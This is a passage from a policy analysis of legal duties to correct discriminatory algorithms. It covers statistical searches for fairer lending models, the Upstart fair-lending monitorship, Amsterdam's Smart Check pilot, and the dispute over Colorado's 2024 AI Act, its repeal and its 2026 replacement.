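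The lender also needs to know when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a comparison of cost and benefit. If training another model costs $100, and the lender values each percentage point of reduced disparity at $10,000, it should continue as long as the expected reduction from the next model is more than 0.01 of a point. The expected reduction shrinks as the search goes on. If a lender trains 100 models in the same way, the last has only a one in 100 chance of beating all the others. The paper's method sets an upper limit on the expected gain from one more model, which a company could show to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

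Hays and colleagues tested the method on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Among models of the same type, disparity often varied by about 20 per cent between the best and worst, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 per cent. After about 60 models, each new one reduced disparity by only hundredths of a per cent. They trained about four million models and estimate that renting the computers would have cost about $165.

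Commercial searches are likely to cost more and may achieve less. Each of these models was trained on a sample of 3,000 people, whereas a lender may have records on millions. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less, so retraining would offer smaller gains. The stopping rule also depends on how much the company values a fairer outcome. A lender that put the value at $1,000 a point instead of $10,000 could stop when the expected gain was still ten times as large. A certificate that further retraining is pointless does not show whether a different target or set of features would have helped.

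### Gains that disappear with new applicants

Choosing the model with the smallest disparity tends to exaggerate the improvement, because part of that model's result may be due to chance. To measure how much of the improvement remains on new data, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models of each type, repeatedly drew samples of up to 100, picked the model with the smallest disparity from each sample, and tested it on people who were not in the original data.

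On the Adult dataset, which researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the improvement persisted. Compared with the average model, the gap in selection rates fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 points for logistic regression and up to 1 point for random forests. Utility rose slightly for random forests but fell slightly for logistic regression. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, where the disparity was already tiny, no reduction was statistically significant.

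Even a successful search often missed the fairest candidate. In the random forest tests on Adult, the selected model was the fairest on fresh data only 30 to 37 per cent of the time. On German Credit the figure was around 1 per cent, about the same as picking one of 100 models at random. A company can therefore search honestly and still reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues argue that the law should not punish a company for that, which would also reduce the risk that careful records of its search become evidence against it.

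A court has a harder problem, because it judges a proposed alternative after everyone has seen the data. Someone could write a rule that approves only the past applicants who repaid, and every applicant since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected future performance. It must be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller disparity. Deciding what is reasonable takes judgement, for example about whether a complicated model has memorised its data.

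The right evidence also depends on what the court is trying to do. A lender may choose arbitrarily between two models that look identical before launch, and real applications may later show that the one it rejected is fairer. Making the lender switch is reasonable, but it is much less reasonable to hold it liable for a difference it could not have seen. Laufer and colleagues suggest using only the data available before launch to judge the company's past conduct, and all the data to decide what it should do next. The first is a question of redress and the second of mitigation.

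Later data is also incomplete, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it has lent to them. It cannot check its predictions about the people it rejected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a statistical test to judge whether an alternative exists, because regulators have only limited data. It also uses a stricter definition, under which the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately. That would rule out Model B in the loan example. Both models are right about eight applicants in ten, but Model B is right about only three of the five men, while Model A is right about four. Whether a fairer model exists can therefore depend on whether accuracy is compared overall or within each group.

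### Finding an alternative from outside

Applicants who sue have to show, without the company's data, computers or engineers, that a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the applicant estimate where the frontier between accuracy and disparity lies for models of the same size as the company's, which takes fewer resources than building a rival model. If the company's model is far from the frontier, it could have been fairer without performing worse.

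Finding the frontier would normally require training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a scaling law, a formula for how the frontier moves as models grow and learn from more data. An applicant could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to the results and extrapolate to the full size. The applicant would need test data, a small sample of the company's training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. A company could disclose these more easily than the model itself, which it may regard as a trade secret.

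The method is not yet ready for use in court. Cen and colleagues derived the formula for only one measure of accuracy and one of fairness, and they tested it on synthetic data, though it still worked there when some of its assumptions were violated. It may be most useful to regulators, who could use it to identify firms that report finding no alternative when the frontier suggests there should be many.

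### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a US lending platform whose models use applicants' education as well as their finances to predict whether they will default or repay early. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that using education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. That December, the three parties agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine the models as an independent monitor. Few outsiders have had such access to a commercial lending model.

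Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know applicants' race or sex, so the monitor had to estimate them. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) uses estimates based on names and addresses. If someone's surname and neighbourhood implied a 50 per cent chance of being Black and a 50 per cent chance of being white, the monitor counted that person as half a member of each group. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use, as an earlier Relman Colfax report explained, so the monitor could not look for disparities affecting them.

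Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 per cent of white applicants' rate, though the public reports omit the exact ratio. The monitor had to look for a less discriminatory alternative if the ratio fell below 0.90. It used that threshold instead of the four-fifths rule's 0.80 partly because developers can adjust an automated model and measure the effect more easily than employers can with an ordinary hiring test.

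The monitor's team tried many combinations of the model's variables and settings. It ruled out any alternative that would create a significant new disparity for another group. Two candidates stood out:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved, figure withheld | Raised to at least 0.90 |
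| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so either model would have increased its direct revenue. But the banks and investors that fund the loans would have expected less profit and might have taken their money elsewhere. Relman Colfax cautions that the profit figures were calculated as if the predictions of Upstart's existing model were correct, when that model probably overestimated defaults.

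To decide whether Model 2 performed well enough, the monitor looked at how much the existing model's error varied. Testing it on five portions of the data gave an average error with a margin of 10 points either way. Upstart had been willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, so the monitor reasoned that an alternative within 10 points would probably meet the company's needs too, a standard that Model 2 met and Model 4 did not.

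Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison and would make its models unacceptably less accurate. It tests two models on the same data and measures the difference between them directly. Invented figures make the disagreement clearer:

| Portion of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of existing model | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 110 |
| Error of alternative | 95 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 135 | 115 |

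The alternative is clearly worse under Upstart's method, because it trails the existing model by 5 points every time. It is acceptable under the monitor's method, because the existing model's average has a margin of about 7 points, which is larger than that gap. Both calculations are correct, but Upstart's method tests whether a difference is real, while the monitor's is meant to test whether it is large enough to matter.

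Upstart's method is arguably more statistically precise, but it leaves little room for a fairer model. Developers tune the existing model to score as well as possible on one measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse on it. The monitor's margin is also flawed, because it shrinks as the amount of testing grows, from 10 points with five portions of data to about 5 with 15, even though the lenders' tolerance for error has not changed. Model 2 would only just have passed with the narrower margin.

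An experiment with older loans gave some support to the monitor's view. It compared a standard model with a fairer one, whose error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests small differences in error measured during development can fade in use, although the test was imperfect because later data had helped shape the fairer model.

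Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so nobody put Model 2 into use. For the same reason, the monitor never checked whether Model 2's predictions were meaningfully less accurate for some groups, which would have disqualified it. The monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same search and margin to future versions, rather than adopt Model 2. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger and a search whenever a model crossed it. But Upstart refused the margin, and the monitorship ended at an impasse, as Upstart's announcement (2024) acknowledged. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

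The monitor was concerned that a company that insists on exactly equal performance will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its search. In the monitor's experience, some loss of measured accuracy is common. Hays and colleagues found little trade-off, but they compared many versions of fairly simple models, while the monitor was trying to match a commercial model that engineers had already optimised. For companies in Upstart's position, the monitor's experience is probably the better guide.

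Upstart also offered a broader defence, reporting in a letter to a federal banking regulator that its model could approve 116 per cent more Black applicants than a traditional one in 2023, at interest rates 34 per cent lower. If so, forcing Upstart to withdraw its model and sending applicants back to traditional lenders could have left many Black borrowers worse off. But that comparison was not a reason to reject Model 2, which the monitor expected to approve even more Black applicants.

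### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than Upstart by using its corrected model on real cases. The model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that city staff should investigate for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in a joint investigation in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant and excluded gender and nationality, but when the city tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others.

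The city changed the weights in the training data, and the disparity shrank. It then ran a pilot with new applications in 2023, and this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city abandoned the project.

A developer that had tested only on past data would have reported a success. Upstart's monitor could retest alternatives only on old loans, so it could not have discovered such a reversal. A remedy step should therefore require a second measurement once the corrected system is in use, covering every group, not only the one the correction was meant to help.

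Withdrawing the model was also easier for Amsterdam than it would be for many companies. Caseworkers could keep choosing which applications to investigate, and the city did not depend on the model for income. But dropping a model doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because caseworkers can be biased too. To learn whether withdrawal helped, the city would have to measure their decisions in the same way.

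### Who should set the tolerance

Upstart's case shows why organizations generally should not be left to judge their own models, even though Amsterdam did so and still stopped. The decisive question was how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up for a fairer model, and Upstart, which had revenue at stake, had the final say. The monitor had the data and expertise to question Upstart's answer, but the agreement gave it no power to impose another. A regulator could settle such disputes by setting the acceptable loss of accuracy, or a method for calculating it, before the company knows which models that would rule out.

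The monitor asked federal regulators for this kind of guidance in 2024. The CFPB removed the effects test from its lending rule in 2026, so it is now unlikely to provide that guidance. That leaves the task mainly to states and to regulators in other countries.

One option is to hold companies to the standards they already apply to themselves. Relman Colfax describes lenders that keep using a model until its performance has dropped by 5 per cent, and suggests that they could accept the same drop in exchange for a smaller disparity. A lender that tolerates this loss from an ageing model would find it hard to argue that it can't accept the same loss from a fairer one.

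That rule would not have settled the Upstart dispute. Upstart typically replaces a model only if the new one reduces error by at least 1 point, because updating has its own drawbacks. If the same threshold were used as a tolerance, a fairer model could be up to 1 point worse, but Model 2 was 4.8 points worse. A regulator would still have had to decide whether more approvals for Black borrowers justified the 3.8 points of error beyond that limit.

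## The objection that a duty to act goes too far

A regulator that decided how much accuracy Upstart had to give up would be taking a business decision out of Upstart's hands. Many companies, trade associations and, since 2025, the US government object to rules of this kind. Their case combines four claims:

- A disparity does not prove wrongdoing, so a duty triggered by numbers punishes lawful practice or works as a quota.
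- Correcting a model for race or sex may itself be disparate treatment.
- Government should not dictate a company's model or its outputs.
- The burden is out of proportion, especially for small firms.

All four came up in the dispute over Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, a 2024 law that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado repealed the law the following month, before it took effect.

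### Disparities, proof and quotas

The Justice Department objected that Colorado's law would make companies act on disparities "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". It predicted in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in *xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online record of the case). In other words, companies would adjust their systems until every group had similar results, whether or not the original difference was lawful.

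A duty to reach a fixed impact ratio would deserve this criticism. The hiring tool in the earlier example advances 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. If the required ratio were 0.8, the employer could comply by advancing 100 more women without checking whether they suit the job. It could also comply by rejecting 125 of the 500 men, since 300 is four-fifths of 375, even though this would help no women.

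The Supreme Court has taken the risk of quotas seriously. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), it held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it told lower courts to demand firm proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, because defendants might otherwise adopt quotas to avoid being sued. Title VII also states that employers need not give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance in their workforce.

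However, a threshold can trigger an investigation without determining its outcome, as the 5 per cent threshold in the Pay Transparency Directive does. Under a similar hiring rule, an employer could keep its tool, whatever the ratio, if it showed that the tool was job-related and that it had looked for a fairer equivalent and found none. The employer would still have to pay for the investigation, but it would not face a penalty for a lawful practice.

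A badly designed trigger would start too many of these investigations. Suppose a tool is unbiased and a regulator tests all 23 of the ratios that a New York audit can contain, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95²³ = 0.69

The real figure would differ because the groups overlap, but many blameless employers would still have to explain disparities that arose only by chance. The regulator could divide the 5 per cent by 23 and require each ratio to be significant at about the 0.2 per cent level. That would bring the chance of any false alarm back to about 5 per cent, but the regulator would miss more of the smaller real disparities.

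Colorado's law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It set no ratio, and a disparity with a lawful justification fell outside the definition. This weakens the quota claim against Colorado but doesn't refute it. A company can't be sure that a court will accept its justification, so a cautious one may remove the disparity rather than risk a ruling against it. The pressure to do so depends on what the company stands to lose, so it would be slight under a duty to investigate and explain, and greater under Colorado's law, which carried penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

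### Whether a correction is itself discrimination

The leading case on correcting a test after seeing its results is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to captain or lieutenant. The pass rates were far apart:

| Exam | White candidates | Black candidates | Hispanic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
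| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

The impact ratios for Black candidates were 0.59 and 0.54, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit, so it discarded the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued the city for disparate treatment.

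The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate impact case by keeping them. Besides the low ratios, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact, and the Court found no such evidence.

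*Ricci* therefore weighs against any law that makes a company cancel results because of a ratio alone. It also supports investigating first, since an investigation can produce the evidence New Haven lacked.

The Court distinguished discarding a test's results from considering beforehand how to give everyone a fair opportunity, and it left employers free to think about race when they design a test. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues on this basis that *Ricci* allows an employer to revise a biased algorithm for future use. The New Haven firefighters had studied for months for an exam whose rules they knew, and the city discarded the results they had earned. When an employer replaces its hiring tool before advertising the next job, no applicant loses a result they have already earned.

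The distinction is less clear for software that runs continuously, because the old version will always have just scored some applicants. An employer could keep those scores and use the new version only for later applicants. Redress is harder to reconcile with *Ricci*. Inviting wrongly rejected women to extra interviews takes nothing from the men who advanced, but withdrawing job offers from those men would look much more like New Haven's decision.

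The risk also depends on how the company uses information about race or sex. It can do so in at least four ways:

- **Measuring.** The employer compares results for men and women, but the model never receives anyone's sex. Every bias audit depends on this.
- **Choosing.** The employer builds several models that ignore sex and picks the fairer of two that perform equally well.
- **Training.** The developer uses sex to give some past records more weight, but the finished model scores new applicants without it.
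- **Scoring.** The model adds points for women or gives them a lower pass mark. Title VII has banned this for employment tests since 1991.

The disputed cases are choosing and training a model. A critic can argue that when an employer prefers a model because it selects more women, the employer is choosing it for its effect on a group, which is how *Feeney* defined discriminatory purpose. The employer can reply that it is removing an unnecessary obstacle and that every applicant faces the same model.

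*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023) gives that reply some support. A Virginia school board dropped the entrance test for a selective high school and reserved places for the best students at each middle school, partly to make the intake more diverse. The staff who read applications did not know the applicants' race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73 to 54 per cent. A federal appeals court upheld the new rules, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. That refusal set no national precedent, and the case did not involve an algorithm. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard concerned a practice closer to scoring, because Harvard's admissions officers considered the race of individual applicants.

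In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), the lawyer and statistician Alice Xiang examines the conflict between technical methods for reducing bias and US law. Most of these methods use protected characteristics or close substitutes for them, while the law strongly prefers decisions that ignore them. Xiang warns that courts could allow a biased algorithm but forbid its correction. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed a rule that would have protected some models from disparate impact claims if they left out protected characteristics and close substitutes. That provision, which the department dropped from the final rule, would have protected many biased models, because a model can reconstruct much of the missing information from combinations of other data.

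Xiang proposes asking what causes a disparity. Discrimination law already depends on whether someone acted "because of" race or sex, and statisticians have methods for estimating causal effects. Suppose women have more gaps in their employment because they do more unpaid care, and these gaps are a poor guide to how well they'd do the job. A developer could use data on sex to estimate how far the gaps lower women's scores and then remove that effect. Under Xiang's approach this would be lawful, because the developer used the data to cancel an effect of sex, not to favour women. But the method depends on assumptions about cause that the data often can't confirm, and an employer and a rejected man might defend different assumptions.

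The Supreme Court has not decided whether companies may use protected characteristics to choose or train a model in this way. A remedy law can reduce the legal risk by asking companies to first try changes that don't use those characteristics, such as dropping a factor that adds little accuracy or choosing a better outcome for the model to predict.

### Control over the model and its outputs

xAI argued that Colorado wanted to make it "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views, especially on racial justice. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, welcomed the lawsuit and accused the state of trying to "micromanage AI development". These are different complaints. One is about how a company builds its model, the other about what the model may express.

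A remedy law doesn't have to tell a company how to build its model. Most existing duties let the company choose the correction and have a regulator check it. California's new privacy rules leave companies even more choice. Businesses must generally let people opt out of significant automated decisions or appeal to a human reviewer. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this requirement exempts tools that only assess ability for hiring or admissions decisions, if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer can therefore avoid the cost of an alternative process by using a fair tool of its own choosing.

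The complaint about expression rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to control or compel speech. The Supreme Court has long let governments ban discriminatory conduct even when someone carries it out in words. In *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), it upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from listing jobs under "male" and "female" headings. A score used to decide who gets an interview looks more like those headings than like an essay. xAI relies on *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. But the designer's product was expression made for a customer, whereas an employer buys a score to make a decision.

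Grok is a harder case than a hiring score because one model is used for many tasks. xAI notes that human resources staff can use Grok to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it in underwriting. The same model also answers questions about history and politics. If xAI retrained it to reduce a disparity in CV screening, some of those answers might change too. A law can limit this effect by covering only products that a developer sells or configures for decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado's replacement act excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it to make them.

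xAI also attacked an exemption in the 2024 law for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department made the same exemption part of its case under the Equal Protection Clause, which limits states' power to treat people differently by race or sex. xAI argued that the law compelled developers to endorse Colorado's views on diversity. But the exemption covered only the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and it allowed such efforts without requiring them. It may still have been unconstitutional, but a legislature could delete it and keep the duty of care.

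Even a duty to explain a disparity can raise a speech problem, because it makes the company write something it might prefer not to. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Courts accept compelled disclosure more readily when it is factual and uncontroversial. A table of selection rates should qualify, but a company's written judgement about whether its tool is fair might not. A requirement to report that judgement confidentially to a regulator may be easier to defend than a requirement to publish it, though the company would still be compelled to write it.

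### Cost and small firms

An assessment costs a small firm more per decision than a large one. If it costs $20,000, an employer that screens 100,000 applicants pays 20 cents per applicant, while one that screens 200 pays $100. Although Hays and colleagues found that computing time was cheap, staff, data and legal advice are expensive.

Lawmakers often respond by exempting small firms. Colorado's 2024 law excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its impact assessments if they used a system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. They still owed a duty of reasonable care. California's rules exempt businesses that fall below three thresholds, including about $28 million in annual revenue and personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year. But a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whatever the employer's size.

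It would often make more sense to require the vendor to do the testing, because it can spread the cost across its customers and pool their results. An employer with 20 applicants would learn little from its own audit. The employer would then only have to use the tested version as instructed and install corrections when they arrive. But a pooled test can miss a disparity at one employer with an unusual job or applicant pool.

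The complaint about cost continued after Colorado replaced its 2024 law with an act that requires no impact assessment and no correction of disparities. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce still considers parts of the proposed rules unworkable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that deployers would have to name every source of their data and, in some cases, list within 15 days every third party that holds relevant information. Crenshaw also asks for at least 12 months to comply and criticizes the state for not publishing a quantitative analysis of the cost. That last criticism is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who proposes a duty to remedy without estimating its cost.

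### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 is the best-known attempt by a US state to combine assessment with a duty to act across many industries. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

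A deployer had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system at least once a year, as well as within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps the deployer had taken to reduce it. A deployer that discovered its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The act set no deadline for correcting the system and did not expressly require the deployer to stop using it in the meantime, though a deployer that did nothing would have struggled to show reasonable care.

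Two provisions softened the duty. A company that completed its assessments and met the act's other requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption. Companies also had a defence if they found and corrected a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, provided they otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

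The defence encouraged companies to correct their systems. The presumption did so less clearly, because it mainly rewarded a company for completing a process. A company could have assessed its model every year, recorded a disparity, tried one ineffective change, and still had an advantage in court. In this respect the act demanded less than its opponents suggested. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not have used it to challenge the presumption.

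Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on the AI industry. A few weeks later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor announced that they wanted to revise it. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that lawmakers could agree only to delay the act. In August 2025 they moved its effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. That month, according to xAI's complaint, Weiser called the act "really problematic" and said it needed fixing.

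By March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group had drafted a replacement, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). xAI did not sue until the following month, so the lawsuit cannot fully explain the repeal.

### The lawsuit and the order halting enforcement

xAI filed its complaint on 9 April 2026. Besides its arguments about speech and equal protection, it claimed that terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague, and that Colorado was regulating business conducted entirely in other states. The claim about other states faces an obstacle in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case the Supreme Court rejected a general rule against state laws with effects elsewhere and let California keep its ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs.

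The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the court agreed the same day. Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung halted enforcement. Weiser may not begin an investigation or any other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The order also covers any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session.

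The judge ordered the pause at the parties' joint request, because it would save them money, use the court's time well and harm nobody outside the case. The order was not a victory for xAI on the merits, since no judge has ruled on whether the 2024 act violated the Constitution.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

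### What the 2026 act dropped and kept

The new act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, lists risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the parts that lawmakers removed. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps several rights for individuals:

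| | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year for most deployers | Dropped |
| Report to attorney general on discovering discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice that a company uses an automated system | Required | Required |
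| Correction of inaccurate personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Opportunity to correct a violation | Defence for companies that find and correct it | 60 days after a notice from the attorney general |

A company must also explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days, including the part the system played. The human reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must also look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the system. People can correct inaccurate facts about themselves but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant could therefore correct a wrong employment date but could not demand a different score because the model treats career gaps unfairly.

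The 60-day period for corrections applies only to breaches of the act, such as a missing notice. The act does not require companies to reduce disparities, so a company can correct every breach without making its system any fairer. The attorney general must offer the 60 days when a breach can be corrected, except to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision expires in 2030.

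These rights provide some redress but very little mitigation. In the hiring example, the tool rejects 700 women and 500 men. If a fifth of each group asks for a review and a tenth of those reviews succeed, another 14 women and 10 men advance. The impact ratio rises from 0.6 to only 0.62:

- selection rate for women: 314 / 1,000 = 0.314
- selection rate for men: 510 / 1,000 = 0.51
- impact ratio: 0.314 / 0.51 = 0.62

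Dropping the duty to correct a model does not necessarily save a company money. At half an hour each, the 240 reviews would take 120 hours of staff time, and the employer would need another round for the next 2,000 applicants. Correcting the model might cost more at first, but every later applicant would benefit.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. That may be enough to answer questions and send some notices, but not to monitor many companies.

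The rules that fill in the details are due by 1 January 2027. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* began with a first draft on 11 August 2026, followed by an interim draft on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before the deadline.

Whether the act applies depends on whether a system "materially influences" a decision. The interim draft presumes that it does if a decision-maker reviewed the system's output about a person and then made a decision consistent with that output. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may agree with the system for independent reasons. But the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without such a presumption, companies could avoid the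 act by having an employee approve every score.

EPIC and two other consumer groups urged the state to strengthen the rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. But the final rules can do little to restore the 2024 duty, because the legislature removed it from the act they implement.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While Colorado was rewriting its law, the federal government was withdrawing from disparate impact, the doctrine behind it. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority, on the ground that liability for unequal results pushes employers towards racial balancing. Several agencies acted on the order. The EEOC moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of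 September 2025. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The CFPB's change to its lending rule, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII and the Federal Trade Commission's retreat followed in 2026.

These decisions determine which cases the government brings, but they don't repeal any statute. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and tenants and homebuyers can still rely on *Inclusive Communities*. The law on credit is less settled, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims.

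The Supreme Court has also not decided whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection. The majority in *Ricci* did not answer that question, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would have to do so sooner or later. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges.

In December 2025, a second executive order, Order 14365, created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the administration published a framework for national legislation, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Another firm, Proskauer, writes in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* that the Colorado case appears to be the government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law since that order.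 An executive order cannot strike down a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

The Colorado case may not produce a ruling on the duty to act. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The docket showed no such request by mid-November 2026. Any new complaint would have to challenge the 2026 act, which omits the duty of care, the impact assessments and the diversity exemption that xAI attacked. If the case ends there, the courts will not decide whether a state can require a company to act on a disparity until another state passes such a law and someone challenges it.

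## The objection that a duty to act duplicates other oversight

A company can accept that unfair systems need correcting and still object to a new law that requires the correction. Unjustified disparities are already unlawful in hiring and housing, and many companies that make automated decisions answer to a specialist regulator. Examiners inspect banks, Colorado's Division of Insurance supervises insurers' models, and the federal health department enforces civil rights law in hospitals. A separate remedy requirement could make these companies document the same problem twice and expose them to conflicting orders. A bank's supervisor might tell it not to change a model until someone has confirmed that the model predicts defaults accurately, while a state attorney general tells it to retrain the model within 60 days.

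The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, complained of duplication even under Colorado's 2026 act, which requires notices and human review but no correction of disparities. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026) argued in July that the act was broader than comparable laws and overlapped with existing ones. A second AFSA letter, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), reported in September that one member expected to spend over $200,000 and four to six months preparing to handle adverse employment decisions, although it makes only 10 to 15 covered decisions a year. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. AFSA doesn't break the figure down, and much of a set-up cost would not recur, but a duty to correct disparities would add to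 the cost of compliance.

### Whether discrimination law already suits algorithms

The law professors Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against the human decisions it was designed for. They think civil rights advocates have mistaken a shortage of information for a weakness in the law.

A worker who brings a disparate impact claim must first identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. This is difficult when people make the decisions. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court would not let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, because thousands of managers had used their own judgement and the women could not show that they had used it in a common way. A screening algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected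 applicant sued a hiring software company, and in 2025 a federal judge described its recommendation system as a "unified policy". The judge provisionally allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action, without deciding whether the software discriminates.

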